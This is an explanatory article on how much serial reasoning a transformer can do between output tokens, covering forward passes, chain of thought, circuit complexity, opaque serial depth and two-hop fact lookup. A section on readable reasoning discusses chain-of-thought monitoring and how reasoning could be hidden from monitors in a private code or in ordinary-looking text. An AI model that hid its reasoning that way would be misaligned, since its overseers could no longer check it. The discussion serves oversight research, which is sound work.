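# How much a language model can reason between output tokens, and what determines it

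## What a model computes between one output token and the next

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their answers this way. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced and tested on machine translation.

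A standard transformer runs through the same number of processing stages for every token, however hard the question is. It produces a token at the end of each run, so it can take further steps only by writing more tokens and reading them back. Some newer designs add hidden steps instead. The number of dependent steps that fit between two tokens determines which questions a model can answer straight away and which it has to work out in writing. This affects cost, because each written token takes another run of the model, and oversight, because people can read written steps far more easily than hidden ones.

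### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through the whole model. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) works through the model's computation one operation at a time. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

Suppose the input is "The opposite of hot is". The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of 1,152 numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state.

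Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes a query from the hidden state at "is" and compares it with a key at that position and at each earlier one. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one, which the layer uses to average another set of vectors, called values, from the same positions. The vector at "is" can therefore pick up information from "opposite" and "hot". Each layer of Gemma 3 1B does this four times in parallel. Attention reaches back only 512 tokens in 22 of the layers and covers the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, in the other four.

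The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It expands the 1,152 numbers to 6,912, applies a simple non-linear function and reduces the result back to 1,152. Both parts add their output to the existing hidden state, so the results of early layers can be carried forward along with those of later layers.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. "Cold" presumably gets most of the probability. The surrounding software either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or takes the most likely one. The chosen token becomes input to the next forward pass. The model does not have to process the earlier text again, because the KV cache stores the keys and values that each layer computed for it.

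### Why the sampled token is the only way back down

At each position, layer 10 uses the output of layer 9 from that position and earlier ones. It cannot use the output of layer 11, even for tokens the model has already processed. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never down to lower layers. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that only layers above layer ℓ can read a state that layer ℓ produced.

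The restriction exists so that, during training, a computer can process every position of a text at once, layer by layer, without any position waiting for the finished result of the one before it. Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction has no benefit when the model is generating text, because the tokens then come one by one anyway.

A transformer's shallow layers can't use what its deeper layers computed at earlier positions, and this can lead to visible errors. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a conversation in which Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash took "bank" to mean a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. The paper's explanation draws on experiments by Lepori and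 colleagues, who found in a different model that the word's meaning was resolved only in the deeper layers. If layer 6 resolves the meaning, layers 1 to 5 can't use it at any later position. One conversation is weak evidence about the cause, and newer models make this mistake much less often, but the limitation itself follows from the architecture.

The exception is the sampled token, which is the only product of the last layer that returns to the first. Wang and colleagues note that a token carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits, which is 18 bits for Gemma 3 1B. The hidden state that the model uses to choose the token, and then discards, consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

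This describes the standard transformer, and some current systems may differ. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped, meaning it runs some layers several times before producing a token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the computation in the company's present frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

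### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A model can deliberately carry intermediate results forward by writing them down. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Once "340" is in the text, it enters at layer 1 like any other input, and every layer can use it. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Researchers established in 2021 and 2022 that prompting models to produce it improves their answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares it to working memory and argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al.) shows formally that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth perform serial computation that it otherwise could not.

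Writing a result down makes it available to the model, but the model may not use it. Mozer and colleagues asked the reasoning version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model chose 42 in its chain of thought. When the user guessed 42, it replied "lower", even though its choice was still in its input.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They usually then train it to imitate worked solutions, and after that apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, the model writes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a program marks the answers, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that led to correct ones. *The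 Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes this order for Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model, with a round of preference training between the imitation and reinforcement learning stages.

In the simplest version of the method, the reward depends only on the final answer. Korbak and colleagues observe that training then shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes the hidden states, reinforcing whatever helps produce a rewarded answer. DeepSeek tried something close to this with R1-Zero, skipping the imitation stage and rewarding only correct answers and adherence to a set format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's responses grew longer on average during training and its performance rose. This is consistent with the extra steps being useful, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the added text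 was needed. The text also became hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes adding thousands of examples of readable, human-like reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

### The count for a model with 32 layers

When a standard 32-layer transformer immediately answers a 500-token prompt with a single token, it processes all 500 positions in parallel at each layer. The longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before is 32 layers long. A 5,000-token prompt would require far more arithmetic, but the chain would still be 32 layers long.

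Now let the model write 200 tokens first. Each takes one forward pass, and the answer takes one more. Every pass can depend on the token that the previous pass produced, so the answer can draw on a chain of up to

201 × 32 = 6,432

layers in sequence. Wang and colleagues give the general form: generating T tokens with L layers yields a serial depth on the order of T × L.

The figure of 6,432 is an upper bound. The model would reach it only if every token it wrote held a result that the next pass needed, and many tokens in ordinary prose don't. Any result the model passes on must also fit into the tokens. In practice, a chain of 200 tokens might contain a dozen results that matter, along with many tokens that only serve the grammar.

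The layer is also an imprecise unit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) asks whether normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer, should count as a layer of its own, and proposes counting elementary operations instead. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read, and gives an upper bound of 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more work in each elementary operation, get 1,954 for the same model. The absolute number therefore depends on the counting rules, but Sheffield and colleagues find that it closely tracks the number of layers across open models, with a few exceptions, so counting layers is good enough for comparing standard transformers.

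In these terms, the 200-token answer has a total depth of up to 6,432 layers and an opaque depth of 32. The written tokens don't add to the opaque depth because a person can read each one.

### Parallel work, serial steps and stored knowledge

When people say that a larger model, or one that thinks for longer, does "more computation", they may be referring to stored knowledge, serial steps or parallel work. To answer "Who taught the father of A?" from memory, a model needs two facts stored in its weights, the numbers set by training: who A's father is and who taught him. It also needs serial steps, because it cannot look up the teacher until it has identified the father. Naming the fathers of A, B and C takes more lookups, but none depends on another, so a model can in principle do all three in parallel, in the same layers.

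Wider layers and more attention heads increase the work a model can do in parallel. More layers increase the serial steps in a pass, and more written tokens increase the serial steps in an answer. More weights provide room for knowledge. Adding ordinary layers increases all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but designers can also change one without changing another. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that sends its input through the same 22 layers twice, so it applies 44 layers in sequence with the weights of 22. Mixture-of-experts models hold many alternative MLPs and use only a few for each token, which adds weights without adding steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that such models probably have lower serial depth than comparable models that use all their weights every time.

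Even in ordinary scaling, depth grows much more slowly than size. In the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined, serial depth rose roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters, which are the weights a model uses for any one token. On that trend, a model with sixteen times the active parameters is only about twice as deep.

How much parallel computation can substitute for sequential steps depends on the problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many problems need more sequential steps for further progress, regardless of how much parallel computation is available. Other problems need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. A person adding 1,024 numbers makes 1,023 additions one after another, but a machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. The number of steps in a human solution is therefore a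 poor guide to the number of layers a model needs.

### The claim under test

The claim is that how many intermediate steps a model can compute between two output tokens depends on its design and training data as well as its size. The obvious alternative is that bigger models can compute more steps and other differences matter little. This is hard to rule out by comparing the models that companies release, because the bigger ones usually have more layers and have often been trained on more data. If the largest model in a family answers two-step questions that the smallest cannot, any of these differences might be responsible.

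Controlled comparisons can separate the effects of a model's size, design and training data. Design matters if, with the number of weights held fixed, changing the number of layers or running the same layers twice changes how many dependent steps the model can complete. Data matters if models with identical architectures, trained on different data, differ in how well they chain facts that they all know. The claim that design and data matter would be weakened if models of equal size performed alike whatever their shape, or if the apparent effect of data was explained by which facts a model had memorised.

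Memorisation can also spoil such a test. A model that saw the sentence "B taught the father of A" in training can answer the earlier question with one lookup, so its success is not evidence of two-step reasoning. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the layer count limits what a model could compute with ideal weights, and training may never find those weights. Mozer and colleagues raise this about a proof that a modest number of layers suffices for certain tracking problems. The proof shows that a solution exists, but not whether a model can learn it. When a 32-layer model fails at a three-step question, it may have too few layers, or it may not have learned to use them that way. Retraining the same design on different data is one way to find out which.

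## How many dependent steps one forward pass can hold

The number of layers limits the serial steps in a pass, but it isn't enough to tell us which problems a model can solve, because each layer does many computations in parallel and some long procedures have short parallel versions. We can learn more from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. Its results cover what a fixed number of layers could compute with the best possible weights.

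### A forward pass as a circuit

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth is also the running time on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits for each problem, with one circuit for each input length n, and study how size and depth grow with n.

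The three classes below all limit the size to a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem inside | A problem outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs | constant | adding two n-bit numbers | parity, i.e. whether the number of ones is odd (proved) |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | parity, multiplication, sorting | tracking five shuffled objects (conjectured) |
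| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs | grows as log n | tracking five shuffled objects | finding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph (conjectured) |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Circuits can use these gates to count, much as attention can count by averaging over every position in a text.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0 in one pass, if the number of bits in each of its values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. That is enough bits to identify any position in the text. The limit follows from the transformer's parallel design, because a longer text makes the equivalent circuit wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will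 have similar limits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

Real models store numbers in 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. Li and colleagues show that at constant precision, with rounding after every operation, a single pass falls within the smaller class AC0, which provably does not contain parity. This limit seems less relevant in practice. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on parity without a chain of thought. Of 18 training runs, 15 reached at least 99.7% accuracy on inputs of up to 256 bits, so TC0 is the better description at these lengths.

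### Tracking shuffled objects

Keeping track of shuffled objects is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0. If five objects start in the order A B C D E, swapping those in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 gives B C A D E. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E. The order of the swaps matters, and a person given n of them would track the objects through n steps.

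A parallel machine can be quicker. The two swaps together amount to one rearrangement, which sends the first object to third place and moves the second and third objects up by one. This rearrangement is the same whichever objects are in those places, so the machine can merge instructions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, then keep merging the results in pairs. Eight instructions take three rounds and n instructions take about log₂ n, which puts the problem in NC1.

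For the problem to be in TC0, the number of rounds would have to stay the same however long the list became. This is possible for some instructions, such as turning a dial with 60 positions, because the order doesn't matter and the machine only has to add up the turns. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for shuffling five objects. He and colleagues rely on a 1989 theorem by David Barrington, which implies that such a shortcut would give every problem in NC1 a constant-depth threshold circuit, making TC0 and NC1 the same class.

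Mathematicians call this the word problem of a finite group. A group here is a set of rearrangements that also contains the result of doing any two of them in a row. All 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S5. The 60 that can be made with an even number of swaps form the smaller group A5, and Barrington's theorem already applies to it. A constant number of rounds is enough for solvable groups, which include the dial and the rearrangements of four objects.

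The claim that a single pass cannot follow five shuffled objects through arbitrarily long lists therefore depends on the standard but unproven conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. Other limits depend on weaker assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a single pass cannot solve linear equations in general unless TC0 equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Because P contains NC1, this would be even more surprising than TC0 equaling NC1. The proof that a single pass stays within TC0 doesn't depend on any conjecture, and neither do the constructions that show what written steps or extra layers make possible.

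### What written steps and extra layers add

A model that can write down intermediate results can follow the shuffles as a person would. It writes the order of the objects after the first instruction, applies the second instruction to that order, and continues. Each pass then needs to apply only one rearrangement, however many instructions there are.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove a similar result for Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. A transformer can simulate t steps of the machine by writing t tokens. Their construction assumes a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching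 positions and normalisation can act on a chosen part of the hidden state. They also show that the gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input, and they found no concrete reasoning problem for which logarithmic growth would help.

Li and colleagues tested this difference in practice by training transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is in TC0, but theorists believe the other three (composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit) are inherently sequential. Without a chain, the models needed a great many layers for the sequential tasks or failed altogether. With a chain, they succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

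Extra layers also help, and surprisingly few are needed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, consider regular languages, the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking five objects is one of them, with a state for each of the 120 possible orders. They prove that a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can solve any such problem on inputs of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. The construction merges neighbours in pairs, at a cost of four layers per round.

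Six rounds need 29 layers, so a 32-layer model has enough layers to follow 64 shuffles. An 80-layer model has enough for 18 rounds, or 262,144 shuffles. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 shuffles for these depths because it doesn't round down to whole rounds.

The same paper describes a transformer that determines whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points, using 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Each round doubles the length of the paths it can detect. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points, but it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for a graph of that size. The construction is more a proof of what is possible than a guide to what real models do.

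The table sets these results side by side.

| What the model has, for an input of length n | What it can compute | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers, no written steps | only problems in TC0 | tracking five shuffled objects, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Fixed layers, about log n written steps | still only problems in TC0 | tracking five shuffled objects, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Fixed layers, about n written steps | all regular languages | anything that needs much more than n² time, or memory that grows faster than n |
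| Fixed layers, polynomially many written steps | exactly the problems in P | everything outside P |
| About log n layers, no written steps | all regular languages, and paths in graphs | linear equations in general, if NC ≠ P |

NC, in the last row, contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in time that grows as a power of log n.

Widening a model has a different effect from adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of layers stays fixed, widening the model by any polynomial in n leaves it inside TC0. Two models with the same number of weights can therefore differ in what they can compute on long inputs if they have different numbers of layers. Running the same layers repeatedly has a similar effect to adding new ones. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can reproduce, in the same number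 of iterations, any deterministic computation that a chain of thought performs.

### The ceiling of a task

These theorems show that, for a given problem, some transformer with a long enough chain can solve it, but not whether a particular trained model needs its chain. He and colleagues address this by asking how accurate a model can be after losing the content of what it wrote.

The ceiling of a task is the highest accuracy that any shallow circuit, meaning one in TC0, can reach on it. The depth and the polynomial limit on size have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise a large enough circuit could store every answer for any single input length. A transformer that runs a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

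The paper then distinguishes three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit answers every input correctly. This is a weak condition, because a shallow circuit might fail only on very rare inputs. For example, if nearly every list of shuffles contains at most three instructions that do anything, a shallow circuit can find and combine those instructions and almost always be right.

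A task is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of inputs. One example is combining a sequence of random rearrangements of five items (elements of the group S5). A shallow circuit can count the rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible results. It can do no better than chance among the other 60, so its accuracy is at most 1/60, twice that of random guessing.

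A task is maximally serial if no shallow circuit does better than guessing. Applying a sequence of random rearrangements from A5 meets this condition. Each rearrangement consists of an even number of swaps, so counting swaps doesn't help narrow down the 60 possible answers, and a shallow circuit can be right at most 1/60 of the time.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about what this implies for a chain of thought. One, called Necessity, is that accuracy falls to the ceiling or below if the chain is replaced with text chosen without reading it, such as filler or a restatement of the question. The proof is that the original chain no longer affects the answer, so the passes that produced it don't count, and only a constant number of passes remains.

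A shallow procedure cannot closely imitate the chains of a model whose accuracy is well above the ceiling. The statistical distance between the imitations and the real chains, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that is right 95% of the time on long A5 problems, the distance is at least 0.93, so the imitations and the real chains hardly overlap. A chain that raises accuracy above the ceiling must therefore contain steps that build on one another, and the number of such steps must grow with the length of the input.

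Once the chain is complete, the model needs only one more forward pass to produce the answer, so by locality a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain. Any long serial computation has to happen while the model is writing the chain.

All three hold however the model was trained, and they don't depend on any conjecture. Only the value of the ceiling for S5 and A5 depends on the conjecture, and for that the paper assumes a slightly stronger version, that the problem is hard at every sufficiently large length. If a task has a ceiling of 1, the theorems don't rule out that a model could lose its chain without losing any accuracy.

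### What happens when researchers erase the chain

He and colleagues first tested small transformers on A5, where the expected result is known. Models that had learned to write the running result after every instruction were always right on lists of up to 128 instructions. When they replaced this chain of results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer reached 71% to 80% with their chains and also fell to chance without them.

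The researchers then tested open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They let each model finish its chain, replaced the chain, and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, this lowered the accuracy of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-32B by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 points on AIME 2025. Without a chain, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most.

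Altering the chain shows where the model gets its answer. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of AIME 2024 problems correctly, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on any model or benchmark, which fits Locality, since the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

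Another experiment in the same paper gives evidence that the loss of 0.52 to 0.82 is not the share of problems that require long serial computation. The researchers gave four Qwen3 models the A5 problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the problems with four rotations. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. But accuracy collapsed in the same way on two solvable groups, where a shallow circuit can find every answer. On a simple counting task, filler barely lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy with short inputs but lowered it by 0.80 with longer ones.

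He et al. expected little or no loss on these easier tasks and acknowledge that they were wrong. The models had evidently learned to work through every problem in writing, even when a shortcut existed. A loss after erasing a chain therefore shows that the model relied on it, but not that a single pass couldn't have solved the problem. The ceilings of MATH-500 and AIME are unknown, so the large losses there don't show how serial those problems are.

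### Counting the operations between readable tokens

The TC0 results describe how depth grows, but opaque serial depth gives a number for a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Each gate works on numbers instead of bits, and either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. The opaque serial depth is the greatest such depth between two readable points.

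Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable, so they count the sequential steps in a circuit they already have, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. They illustrate this with a small MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the results in pairs (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

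The same method applies to the Gemma 3 models. In Gemma 3 1B, each of the 22 layers with short-range attention has a depth of 169, and each of the four with long-range attention has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Looking up the input tokens and producing the output scores adds 48.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At maximum text length |
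|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Text length has little effect on depth. Doubling the text adds 8 operations for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Depth is constant in TC0 but grows with text length here because these gates combine only two numbers at a time, so a sum over the whole text takes several rounds. The largest model has roughly 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

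Changing the architecture can matter far more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give general bounds, up to constant factors, for a network with L layers, T tokens and D-dimensional hidden states.

| Architecture | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that feeds hidden vectors back for C steps in place of a written chain | L × C × (log T + log D) |
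| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between questions | no bound |
| Text diffusion model, which revises a whole draft repeatedly | the depth of one revision, if people can read the drafts |

The paper's finding that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth is based on a single comparison. An automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model, with 11 billion active parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,570, so the difference in layers accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap.

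The remaining difference may not be due to sparsity either. The calculation for the mixture-of-experts model used a text of only 512 tokens, but by the formula above, a text that short would lower the count for Gemma 3 12B by only about 130 operations. Normalisation is a more likely cause. Gemma 3 normalises its queries and keys and the output of each attention and MLP block, which adds about 50 operations per layer by the hand count. The description of the other model mentions no such steps. A fair test would compare two models that have the same layers and normalisation and differ only in whether their MLPs are sparse. The current comparison mostly shows that designers can reach a given number of active parameters with fewer layers.

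### From necessary chains to readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues argued that long serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, where people or monitoring software can check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed the measure to make this argument precise. They want AI systems to have high serial depth overall but low opaque serial depth.

This argument depends on the written text being understandable as well as necessary, but the theorems cover only necessity. He and colleagues point out that their results don't require a chain to be readable or to give the model's true reasons. A chain in a private code would satisfy Necessity as well as one in English.

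Models learn to write by predicting human text, so the tokens in a chain of thought should mean roughly what they mean to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this to hold for current reasoning models but warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken it, because that training rewards text for being useful to the model. They cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. They also accept that a developer could probably train a model to hide computation in ordinary-looking text.

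Their measure also relies on someone's judgment about which points count as readable, because there is no precise definition. A readable token is only a snapshot of the computation. If one draft from a text diffusion model gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. And the argument applies only to reasoning that is too long for one pass, because a plan that fits within the opaque depth needn't appear in the text.

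### What the theory says about short inputs

The main objection to these limits is that they may have little to do with the questions people actually ask. The TC0 theorem applies to sufficiently large inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer might easily solve the excluded problems for small inputs. The opaque depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B is an upper bound on arithmetic operations. Many of these are additions within a single sum, so the figure doesn't show how many facts the model can look up in sequence.

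Experiments on small transformers show that the objection is largely right about the numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) trained models with 6 to 24 layers on A5 and measured the longest list of instructions each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. That length grew exponentially with the number of layers, as the theory predicts, doubling with about every five added layers. But the best models did far better than the construction in the proof, which guarantees only 16 instructions for 24 layers, while the line fitted to their results gives about 300. Widening a six-layer model helped much less, adding about seven instructions for each doubling of the width.

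He and colleagues ran a similar test and found that models could follow about 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Their four-layer models followed more instructions than the roughly 23 that Merrill and Sabharwal's fit gives for six layers of the same width. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different training procedures and slightly different accuracy thresholds, but it suggests that the number of layers alone doesn't determine how many steps a trained model completes.

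Trained models can also perform well below what their layers allow. One of the solvable groups in He and colleagues' tests has a ceiling of 1, yet their four-layer models reached only 25% on lists of 128 instructions without a chain. The models had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest. The training signal made an even larger difference. Models trained on the correct running result at every position could solve the 60-position dial with eight instructions, while models with the same architecture trained only on the final answer stayed at chance.

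Depth doesn't as easily explain another of their experiments, which trained four-layer models to write only some of the running results. Accuracy stayed at chance unless the models wrote all of them. He and colleagues take this as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input. But a model that writes every second result only has to apply two instructions per pass, and models of the same depth had followed about 30 in one pass when trained differently. Four layers were enough for the computation, so the failure must come from what the models learned.

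## How trained models combine facts inside one pass

The small transformers in those experiments each learned a single puzzle, whereas a general language model learns a vast number of facts from ordinary text, mostly without explicit training in chaining them. Researchers study this chaining with two-hop questions, in which the second lookup depends on the result of the first. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to its performer, John Lennon, and then to his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the question doesn't name.

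### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, tested the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often failed even when they could answer both halves separately. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the full answer right ÷ questions with both hops right)

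*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B answered both single hops correctly for all 20 chains tested, but answered only 11 of the 20 full questions correctly. Two other models of similar size also failed about half of the full questions. They typically gave the bridge as their answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

The gap is generally smaller in larger models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured it on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and translating a word's antonym into Spanish. The gap fell from 72% for the 1B version of Llama 3 to 39% for the 405B version, but nearly all of the drop came by 70B. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%. The reasoning model o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, had a gap of 18%, though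 the two models also differ in other ways.

### One question through the layers

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines how six open models with 32 to 80 layers process two-hop questions. One of the two kinds of method it uses is probing, which reads information out of a hidden state. The simplest probe, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the highest-scoring words.

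Biran and colleagues mainly used a more sensitive probe called Patchscopes. They recorded a hidden state while the model processed the question and inserted it into another prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with a blank entry. If the model filled the blank with John Lennon, the hidden state must have encoded him.

Probing shows that information is present, but the model may not be using it. Activation patching tests whether it is used by replacing a hidden state partway through a pass and checking whether the answer changes. Attention knockout is a related test that stops one position from attending to another.

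These methods revealed three stages:

- **Finding the bridge.** At the token "Imagine", where the first hop ends, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it went on to answer correctly. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at about layer 9 on average when the final answer was right.
- **Passing it on.** Information about the bridge then moved to the last token, "is", where the model produces its answer. Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.
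- **Finding the answer.** The answer became readable at the last token in 71% to 86% of the questions that the models got right. In Llama 3 8B it first appeared at about layer 14 on average.

A person would do the lookups in the same order. But the layer numbers are averages over the cases where the probe worked, so they don't give the exact layers for any single question.

### When the bridge comes too late

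Each layer has its own weights, so a fact the model can look up in layer 8 may not be available in layer 20. If the model identifies Lennon only at layer 18, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name may already have run. Biran and colleagues proposed this as a reason models fail to combine facts they can recall separately.

They tested it with back-patching. They ran a question the model had answered wrongly, copied a hidden state from a later layer, and ran the question again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the model use its early layers a second time, without any new training. The table shows the results for the better of the two positions they tried.

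| Model | Layers | Mean layer where the bridge first appears, right answers | The same, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

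The repair rates are probably too high, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers led to the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may have been luck. The direct evidence that the bridge appears late when models fail is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared clearly later in wrong answers than in right ones, but in Llama 2 7B the difference was tiny, and in two other models the bridge appeared earlier in wrong answers. A late bridge therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not all.

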